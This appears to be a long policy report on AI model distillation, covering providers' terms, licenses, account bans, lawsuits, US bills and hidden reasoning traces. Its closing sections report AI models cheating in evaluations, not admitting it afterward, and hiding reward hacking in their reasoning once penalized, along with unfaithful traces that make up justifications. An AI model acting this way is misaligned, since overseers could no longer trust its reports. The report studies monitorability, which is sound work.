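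Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) have the shortest clause, which forbids customers to develop models that compete with the Gemini API and related services. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) have the strictest. Since October at the latest, they have barred business customers from training any AI system on Grok's outputs, competing or not, unless their order form allows it. SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026), in force since August, also forbids developing products or services that compete with the company "directly or indirectly". SpaceXSI is the successor to xAI, which Musk testified had partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

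The table applies these clauses to four projects. It is a reading of the wording, and the companies might decide differently.

| Project | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital trains a mail sorter for its own use | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Needs permission |
| A startup trains a summarizer and sells it | Unclear | Allowed, if the help article's list prevails | Unclear | Needs permission |
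| A university trains a general chatbot and publishes the weights | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without permission | Probably forbidden | Needs permission |
| A startup sells a coding assistant that calls the model but trains nothing | Allowed by this clause | Possibly forbidden | Allowed by this clause | Possibly forbidden |

The unclear cases arise because these models have so many uses. ChatGPT summarizes documents, so a company that sells a summarizer competes with OpenAI in some sense. But ChatGPT also translates, drafts contracts and plans holidays, so by that reasoning almost any language model competes with it. A coding assistant is an unclear case for Anthropic because Anthropic sells one too, even though many of its customers make them.

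A customer can also become a competitor through Anthropic's actions alone. If a company builds a contract-review tool on Claude and Anthropic later launches its own, the company's tool becomes a competing product. Anthropic can also end any contract without cause on 30 days' notice.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI assign their rights in the outputs to the customer, and Google doesn't claim ownership. But customers of all four providers promise not to use the outputs in certain ways. Few cases have tested whether a court would enforce that promise.

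### What open-weight licenses allow

A developer who wants a teacher without these restrictions can use a model with public weights, but has to check its license. The MIT and Apache 2.0 software licenses don't restrict training a competing model. Keenable's *Nine post-January 2026 open-weight models clear a strict permissive-license test* lists GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemma 4 31B among the models released under one of these licenses. Google forbids customers to train a competing model on Gemini, but it allows them to train one on Gemma, which it distilled from Gemini, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026).

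Meta has loosened its restrictions on using Llama's outputs to develop other models. IntuitionLabs notes that the Llama 2 license barred using outputs "to improve any other AI model" and that later versions narrowed the ban. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) says Llama 4's license lets developers distribute a model built from Llama's outputs if its name begins with "Llama". The few companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Tencent's Hunyuan license still restricts training on outputs, and it doesn't cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

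Other Chinese developers have both loosened and tightened their license terms. RedMonk reports that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive license than K2. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version.

### Bans and identity checks

Banning an account is the mildest way to control access because it affects one customer at a time. Providers' contracts make it easy. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" has broken the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer without prior notice where it considers that reasonably necessary. SpaceXSI normally gives customers at least two business days to fix a problem, except in urgent or repeated cases. A suspended customer still owes SpaceXSI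 its fees and may have to reimburse the company for the cost of the suspension before regaining access.

Banning an account stops it from collecting more text, but this matters little to a copier with thousands of accounts. At Alibaba's reported peak, each of its 3,500 accounts carried about 0.03% of the traffic. An honest business usually has one account, and if its product runs on Claude, a ban takes the product offline. Proxy resellers make bans even less effective against copiers and more harmful to ordinary users. They routinely open replacement accounts, and when a provider closes one that served both a copier and ordinary users, the ordinary users lose service too. OpenAI forbids customers to trade API keys or resell access to their accounts, and Anthropic forbids resale that it hasn't approved. These rules give the providers grounds to close a reseller's account once they have found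 it.

Customers have often had trouble learning why a provider acted against them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. The survey dates from 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published enforcement totals, but customers can't learn from these what they did wrong.

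Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate when it asks them to verify who they are and how they use Claude. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was introducing ID checks for organizations that wanted its most advanced models, and that one government ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. If every account needed its own document, the campaign in Anthropic's June complaint would have required almost 25,000 documents. That would be a serious obstacle for a lab working alone, but a reseller can collect documents over a long period and spread the cost over all its customers. Anthropic says such services already use false identities.

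These checks reduce honest users' privacy. Evaluators can no longer test a model anonymously. Other people may not want to show an AI company their passport, and some have no suitable document.

### Excluding countries and their companies

The providers also sell only in certain countries. Anthropic attributes its list of supported countries to legal, regulatory and security risks, and China isn't on it. This stops a Chinese lab from opening an account at its real address, but it also excludes everyone else who lives there, including a doctor in Shanghai who wants help with an English paper.

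Many such people turn to resellers, which undermines the rule. Copiers can hide their traffic among these users' ordinary requests. Anthropic says resellers also often save conversations, so some of the text that Chinese labs train on may exist only because honest users couldn't buy access directly. A provider could weaken the resellers by selling to vetted individuals in China, but it would then have to distinguish doctors, for example, from lab employees posing as doctors.

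Chinese companies could also get around a regional rule by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) announced a rule against this. The rule excludes organizations controlled from an unsupported region through ownership, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Indirect ownership can be hard to judge. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that owns 60% of a Japanese startup, it controls both, even though its economic share in the startup is only 36%.

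Anthropic argued that laws in countries like China can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude for distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive emphasized military and intelligence uses in comments to the *Financial Times*. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* had also pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that companies used to obtain US technology. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible revenue loss in the hundreds of millions and called the rule the first public move of its kind by a major US AI firm.

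Anthropic's ownership rule lets it refuse a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that signs up under its own name. The rule did not keep Alibaba out, if Anthropic's figures for 2026 are right. Customers can avoid the ownership test completely by buying through a reseller, because the provider sees only who owns the reseller's account, and often not even that. The rule also blocks honest companies that have no interest in training models, such as a game studio in Los Angeles with a Chinese parent. Anthropic argues that such a studio could not refuse an order from Beijing passed on by its owner. That is a reason to worry about the data the studio holds, but a weaker reason to stop it from using a model to translate dialogue.

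### Keeping a model off the market

The most severe restriction is to sell a model to very few customers. According to RedMonk, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it feared attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for defenders, and has since announced an extension to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

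Limiting a model to approved organizations works better against copying than any of the other controls. Copiers can't collect the model's outputs if nobody will sell them access, and resellers have no access to offer unless an approved organization leaks its own. The protection weakens if the provider distills the restricted model into a smaller one that it sells more widely, because copiers can then train on the smaller model's outputs to gain some of the same skills.

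People outside the chosen group cannot use the model, even to protect themselves. RedMonk describes a similar problem with commercially available models. When rogue OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, the company asked frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open model, instead. A small hospital or town council that isn't on an approved list may also have to rely on an open model, with less expertise.

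### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

US companies have used these rules against each other. In August 2025, *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, its programming agent, before GPT-5 launched, and called this a direct violation of its terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and used them to compare Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic's stated complaint was about the use of its coding tools and did not mention training on Claude's text.

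OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard in the industry and that it was disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes this reply and Anthropic's promise to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models.

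The promise is hard to apply because developers normally use benchmark results to adjust their own models, and WIRED's sources said OpenAI did so with its comparisons. If such adjustments count as building a competitor, a rival may run the test but not act on the result. Anthropic's clause on competing products has no exception for benchmarking, so OpenAI's remaining access depended on what Anthropic chose to allow.

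A company can also lose access to a model because of who might acquire the company. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to acquire. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic had not accused Windsurf of copying. Windsurf's users had little notice before they lost a model they relied on.

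### Researchers who test for safety

Several of these contracts also forbid what safety testers do. A researcher who wants to know whether people can persuade a model to help with a poison, for example, has to try persuading it. OpenAI and Google prohibit bypassing their protective measures. SpaceXSI prohibits jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting", except by an official testing team or with its written consent.

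In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that researchers avoid some work because they fear lawsuits or losing their accounts. In their view, the companies' own access programs don't solve the problem because the companies pick the researchers. They proposed that developers promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). Independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers, and researchers who lost access could appeal.

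Companies have adopted parts of this. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agreed not to retaliate legally against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. These commitments mainly protect researchers from lawsuits. They help less when automated systems wrongly flag a researcher for distillation and the company closes the account before anyone asks what the prompts were for.

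Providers have some reason to be careful, because a copier could pose as a safety researcher. They can't tell the two apart by the number of requests, since a useful training set can be smaller than many benchmarks. A university that vouched for an account would give the provider better information, and would have its own reputation to protect.

### Customers who may not become rivals

Academics who build open models are in a weaker position than safety testers, because they do train on the outputs. Anthropic's help article rules out training general text models on them, with no exception for noncommercial work. The practice is common enough that even a nonprofit institute's Olmo models were partly distilled from closed ones. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that open-source developers used to worry a lot about losing access, which mostly didn't happen. Providers have since begun to enforce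 the rule, and these developers now depend on providers continuing to overlook what they do. Olmo's developers also disclose which models they distilled from, which gives a provider better evidence against them than against a company that hides its data.

The broader objection is that a provider can use these terms to choose its competitors. IDC (2026) argues that federal limits on open models, which it says OpenAI and Anthropic have sought, would protect incumbents from competition. The contract terms raise the same concern on a smaller scale. As more companies use frontier models to help write their software and research, a ban on using them to build a rival puts newcomers at a greater disadvantage.

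Anthropic gives two reasons for its rule. The first is that a model trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic can't see how people use it. The second is that Anthropic objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors, and it compares itself with other software companies that don't want their services to undermine their own products. Many software contracts contain a similar clause, but those usually concern a narrow product, while a general-purpose model competes with a large part of the software industry.

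Safety explains the rule less well. A rule designed only for safety would let a customer train a general chatbot with good safeguards, and would forbid training a specialized model to find software flaws even if Anthropic didn't sell one. The actual rule depends on whether the customer's model competes with Anthropic's products. Anthropic could meet much of the objection by publishing its conditions for granting permission, so that a well-run academic project would know how to qualify.

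Developers who don't want to ask permission can use Chinese models, which Nvidia used in training Nemotron. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on them too. For example, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the programming tool Cursor launched its Composer 2 feature in March 2026 on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. The same month, the Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting DeepSeek's license file.

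RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of enterprise usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. The 63% figure overstates their share of the whole market, since many businesses buy closed models directly from the developer. Price explains some of the growth, because Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5. Businesses also want the freedom to modify a model and train on its outputs, which depends on the license. Moonshot's license changed between K2 and K3, so a US company that chose Moonshot to avoid an American provider's terms now has to check Moonshot's terms too.

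## Using law and government action against copying

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, so a provider that wants to do more than close accounts has to rely on an older kind of legal claim. Some of these claims work well against a reseller but badly against the lab that trains on the text. In a hypothetical case, a lab in Shenzhen buys a million of Claude's replies from a reseller in Singapore, some of them including reasoning that Anthropic hides. The reseller opened its accounts under false names and accepted Anthropic's terms each time, but the lab accepted no terms and owns nothing in the United States.

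### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, Anthropic would have to show an agreement, a breach and a loss. It has the first two against the reseller, but the loss is harder to measure if the reseller paid full price. Anthropic has no contract with the lab. It could accuse the lab of inducing the reseller's breach, but it would have to prove that the lab knew about the terms and intended the reseller to break them.

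Even a customer who agreed to a provider's terms may have a defense. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson point out that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Model outputs mostly have no copyright, so a provider that forbids certain uses of them is claiming by contract a kind of control that Congress never granted. A federal judge in California used similar reasoning in 2024 to dismiss X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from the site. Lemley and Henderson think that bans on building competing models are even less likely to survive in court than bans on harmful uses. They also note that developers had suspended accounts over such terms but had never sought damages or a court order.

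The best-known decision on the other side is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). An appeals court enforced a license that restricted what buyers could do with a database of telephone listings, even though the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. This reasoning would help Anthropic against the reseller but hurt it against the lab, which agreed to nothing. Anthropic would probably do better relying on the reseller's promises about access, such as not giving a false name, because a rule about what people may do with text looks much more like copyright than these promises do.

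### Copyright

Copyright binds even those who have no contract with the provider, but American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the reply's author. If a prompt did contribute enough, the author would be whoever wrote it, in this case the lab doing the copying. Anthropic's terms also assign its rights in the outputs to the customer.

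The law against breaking digital locks has the same weakness, because it only protects locks on copyrighted works. Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning, but if nobody owns a copyright in that text, getting around the encryption probably doesn't violate this law.

Providers also have a tactical reason to avoid copyright claims. To win one against a distiller, OpenAI would have to argue that something it owns passes from its model into the text the model generates, and from that text into another model's weights. Authors and publishers make nearly the same argument in their lawsuits against AI companies, so a provider's victory could help the people suing it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions these lawsuits alongside the companies' own complaints about distillation.

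### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act fits the Shenzhen case better. Anthropic would have to prove that it took reasonable steps to keep some information secret, that the information is valuable because it is secret, and that the lab obtained it by improper means or knew that the reseller had. The act counts misrepresentation as improper but allows reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions). An honest customer who studies Claude's answers can plausibly call that reverse engineering, but the argument is weaker for a reseller that lied to get the answers or a lab that knew about the lie.

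Secrecy is the difficult part of a trade secret claim. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public, so a single answer is not secret, though a very large collection might be. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that taking millions of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up each quote. Hidden reasoning is easier to defend as a secret because providers encrypt it and train their models not to repeat it, but this does not apply to the reasoning traces that Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used to display.

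Anthropic would also have to say exactly what the secret is. "Claude's ability to write software" is too vague, but a set of traces that it can identify in its logs might be specific enough. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, accusing it of using prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. A few pages of instructions are much easier to define as a secret than the skills a student model learns from a million replies.

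IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a think tank that favors government intervention, proposes that Congress declare that foreign companies found to have extracted a model "are deemed" to have engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. This would allow sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property without a court having to decide whether the text was secret.

### Computer fraud

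The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is an anti-hacking law that also lets victims sue. A provider must show that someone used its computers without authorization, or entered an off-limits part of them, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A startup that signs up honestly and trains a rival model on the replies has therefore probably broken its contract but not this law.

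Someone who uses a stolen API key is in a much worse position. Accounts under false names fall somewhere in between, because the provider let the customer in but wouldn't have if it had known who the customer was. The provider's claim gets stronger once it has told a particular company to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation because Power kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it by letter to stop.

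According to CNAS, using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud, and handling the payments may be money laundering. It cites a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The customers wanted to make sexual deepfakes, not train models, but a reseller that supplies distillers could face similar claims. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests that damages would be hard to collect.

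In the invented case, Anthropic has a good claim against the reseller and a possible trade secret claim against the lab. But Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments, and the reseller could reopen under another name if it lost. Anthropic would also have to hand over evidence of how it identified them, and providers prefer to keep their detection methods secret. These obstacles help explain why the companies have turned to the government.

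### What the White House memorandum does

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4). According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it commits the government to sharing information with US companies about the copiers and their tactics, helping companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

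None of these prohibits anything or punishes anyone. The fourth is only a promise to "explore a range of measures". IAPS complains that Kratsios didn't name the legal powers the administration would use, explain how it would enforce them, or mention chip exports.

His description of the harm is more careful than some of the rhetoric that followed. According to Asia Times, he wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies release competing products that match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but accused the copiers of deliberately removing safeguards, along with features meant to keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* points out that the administration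 wants American developers to build its own political preferences into their models under the name of neutrality. Losing a government's preferred political tone does not endanger the public the way losing a safeguard against cyberattacks does.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go further.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
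| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) | Reps. Huizenga and Moolenaar | Identify foreign copiers, list them publicly and allow sanctions | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, 43–0, in April |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Sens. Banks and Schiff | Help rival AI companies work together against espionage and other security threats | Introduced in July |
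| Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026 (S. 5252) | Sens. Hagerty, Kim, Tim Scott and Cortez Masto | Deter foreign extraction of US models | Sent to the Senate Banking Committee in August |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Reps. Harrigan and Whitesides | Have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation attacks | Announced in October |

The most detailed is H.R. 8283. The official summary of U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) limits its purpose to "closed-source, American-owned" models, so copying OpenAI's open gpt-oss would fall outside it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work:

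1. Within 180 days, the government decides which companies from countries of concern have carried out "model extraction attacks", and which services supplied the fraudulent accounts.
2. It reports to Congress 30 days later and updates the findings every year for three years. It also publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add each company, and certain affiliates it owns, to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods and technology.
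4. The president may freeze the company's property in the United States but doesn't have to.

The bill originally assigned the assessment to the State Department. IAPS reports that the committee reassigned the assessment to the Commerce Department, which also oversees the Entity List.

Just Security argues that leaving sanctions to the president has an advantage, because the president could offer to withhold them if a lab stopped copying. But the president could also do nothing, or drop the threat in exchange for something unrelated, such as a trade deal. The reports to Congress would at least make inaction visible. They might also show how much each lab gained, which company disclosures have not.

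Critics worry about how officials would decide who belongs on the list. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the objection that the bill relies too heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. If breaking those terms were enough, OpenAI or Anthropic could widen the grounds for federal sanctions by changing them. The critics would require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it names, which is reasonable given the errors in the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI.

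The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) opens with the same stated purpose as the House bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the July bill as a way for competitors to defend themselves jointly. According to Johnson, the October bill would require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers depend on. All the bills still need votes in both chambers. H.R. 8283 might pass as part of the annual defense bill, but in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to adopt it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

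### Sanctions and their reach

The administration could act without a new law, but as of mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

A listing might not achieve much. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing or a model's replies through an API as controlled items, so an American provider could lawfully keep answering a listed company's requests. Even with a legal ban, a provider would still have to work out which customers were secretly working for the listed company. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons, but by Anthropic's account Zhipu still used Claude heavily in 2026.

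CNAS supports the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would let the Commerce Department regulate access through the cloud and APIs. In the meantime, it wants the president to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and issue an order against unauthorized distillation. The order would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in documented distillation campaigns and bar American companies from providing AI services to the labs behind those campaigns. If the labs continued, the government would freeze their assets too, which would cut them off from most business with American companies and banks.

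Freezing a lab's assets could seriously harm it if it wants to sell abroad, but it would also hurt Americans. Just Security warns that a freeze would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for US firms that have built products on the labs' open models. Cursor, whose Composer 2 runs on a Moonshot model, would presumably be one of them. The emergency powers act also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It's unclear whether published model weights qualify.

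### Whether copying strengthens the case for chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit Chinese developers' computing power. Supporters and critics of this policy both cite distillation. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic used distillation to argue for tighter controls. IAPS also supports tighter controls, because a lab needs chips to turn the text it collects into a competing model. But FDD Action (2026), which also wants a hard line, calls distillation a loophole that lets China get around the controls. Similarly, AsiaOne reports that a former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because one expensive request to an American model can be used many times.

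Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, copying replaces only some of the chips a lab needs. The final training of V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took another 101,000. If DeepSeek had replaced all of that reinforcement learning with copied traces, it would have saved less than 4% of the combined total. The share would be larger today, because developers now use more computing power for reinforcement learning, and copying can also save a lab from failed experiments. But a lab that copies still has to train a strong base model and run the finished product for millions of users.

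Both sides can be partly right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese lab has 100 units of computing power, its American rival has 300, and progress is proportional to computing power. If copying makes each of the Chinese lab's units 30% more productive, the lab performs as if it had 130, so chip controls preserve less of the American lead. But 10 more units would then add as much as 13 did without copying, so each additional shipment of chips would help the lab more.

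If copying only spares the lab 30 units of work, the lab also ends up at 130, but 10 more units are still worth 10. Distillation then weakens the controls without adding a reason to tighten them. The first version is closer to how reasoning models develop, since copied traces can let a student model solve problems on which it would otherwise waste reinforcement learning. That supports the argument for restricting further chip sales, but not the claim that restrictions will stop the copying, because fine-tuning on a small, well-chosen set of traces takes only a few GPU hours.

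### China's response

The State Department reportedly told American diplomats in April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting if the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. The Cyberspace Administration of China didn't respond to Reuters.

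That offer may achieve very little. American companies avoid copyright claims against distillers, and no American court has ruled that extracting a model's abilities is trade secret theft, so Beijing can promise to act against theft while denying that any took place. US officials would be more likely to reach agreement on stolen cards, stolen API keys and false identities, where it doesn't matter who owns a model's replies. Chinese businesses are among the victims of these resellers, judging by what Anthropic says it found in the relayed traffic.

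An analysis from Fudan University describes the April memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, particularly its open models. Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar of international security, wrote that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

### When competitors compare customers

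Antitrust law makes providers cautious about sharing information about anyone who copies their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, so if they share information about a customer and all refuse to serve it, that may be a sensible security measure or an illegal agreement to keep the customer out of the market. The legal risk is greater when the customer is building a competing product, as many are.

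Courts would normally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. Just Security expects narrow sharing about fraudulent accounts and attack methods to pass that test, but says cautious company lawyers will slow it until the government gives clearer guidance. Bloomberg reported in April that companies were sharing little for this reason. Just Security and CNAS both cite a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress wrote an exemption for such sharing into law in 2015. The exemption doesn't clearly cover distillation, because the copiers misuse a service they can sign up for rather than break into a network.

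The Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, also restricts what providers may disclose about customers and their messages. CNAS recommends sharing only account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashes. Hashes are short codes that let two companies discover they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Social media companies already use them to find copies of terrorist videos.

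Sharing evidence is easier to justify than jointly deciding whom to block. If each provider decides for itself how to act on a tip, a wrongly suspected startup may keep at least one supplier, whereas a common blacklist would cut it off from all of them. IAPS favors cooperation but says any exemption should preserve competition and data privacy. An exemption could do this by covering technical signs of fraud and excluding information about what a customer is building.

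### Protection from theft or from cheap competitors

American developers would benefit commercially if the government kept Chinese models off the market, even if no copying had occurred. Critics therefore suspect that complaints about distillation are partly a way to get rid of cheaper rivals and open models.

Congress has given them some support. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open models. It accuses Chinese labs of harvesting the outputs of American models, but it also objects that they sell "at prices American developers struggle to match" with help from the Chinese state, and compares them to Huawei and the drone maker DJI. The committees found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States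 has no competitive open alternative. Worries about subsidies and dependence may be good reasons for a policy, but they would apply equally to a Chinese model built without distillation.

Supporters of the bills can answer that the measures target conduct. Kratsios accepted legitimate distillation, and H.R. 8283 would not apply to an academic in Edinburgh or a startup in California that trained a model on Claude's replies. Zhou finds that the US government is combining technical defenses, limits on government purchases and support for American open models rather than banning Chinese ones outright. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would give customers more choice.

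But the bill also leaves out American companies, so it would not put xAI on the list of attackers, despite Musk's testimony. Supporters justify the difference by citing the threat from China, and military use is a real concern. That argument is a weaker defense against the charge of protectionism, because two companies could copy the same model and only the foreign one would face sanctions.

A measure's details show fairly well what it protects. Penalties for using stolen credentials don't affect honest competitors, however low their prices. IAPS's proposal to stop federal agencies from using any model made by a listed company is broader because it would also cover models the company built without copying, though security may justify stricter rules for government systems. A ban on private use of Chinese open models would protect American developers the most and do the least to prevent copying,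 because Chinese labs could still collect Claude's replies and sell the resulting models everywhere else.

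## Keeping providers accountable when reasoning is hidden

Hiding a model's reasoning from copiers also hides it from people with good cause to check what the model did. Suppose a company's agent deletes the wrong customer records. The developer who built the agent wants to know what misunderstanding led to the deletion. The finance department wants to know why the job cost three times the usual amount. If the customers sue, a judge may want to know whether the model's reasoning mentioned the risk. A summary of the reasoning would help some of them more than others.

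| Who is asking | What they want to know | What a summary supplies | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the agent went wrong | The plan and the main steps | Small assumptions and passing doubts |
| Customer checking a bill | Whether the model used the tokens on the invoice | A rough idea of the work involved | The text to count |
| Researcher | How the model's reasoning relates to its behavior | The topics it considered | Exact wording, and a way to tell the model's omissions from the summarizer's |
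| Outside evaluator | Whether the model cheated, held back or noticed the test | Obvious cases, if the summarizer keeps them | Brief remarks that change how to read a result |
| Regulator or court | What happened, and what the provider could have known | An outline of events | The original record |

The company's own logs record every tool call, so the developer can see what the agent deleted and in what order, but often can't tell why.

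The developer can also ask the model to explain itself, but the answer may be wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes hacking exercises in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When the institute asked the models afterward whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

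### What readers can learn from a trace

The best-known evidence that traces are worth reading is an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025. A reasoning model had learned to cheat while training on programming tasks, for example by making a program quit before its tests could fail. OpenAI used a second model to look for one form of this cheating. This monitor caught 95% of cases when it had access to the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

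The experiment also showed that a developer can destroy this advantage by penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating. When OpenAI did this, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers warned that the chance to monitor AI reasoning might not last, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic Sound Alarm* reported. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that on hard tasks a model needs its reasoning trace as working memory, so the trace has to contain real reasoning steps. They asked developers to measure monitorability (how well people can detect a model's misbehavior by reading its trace) and to consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

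Anthropic had published less encouraging results that spring. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

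Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. The models chose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, but in most settings less than 2% of their traces mentioned relying on the hint. The traces often contained a made-up justification for the wrong answer instead.

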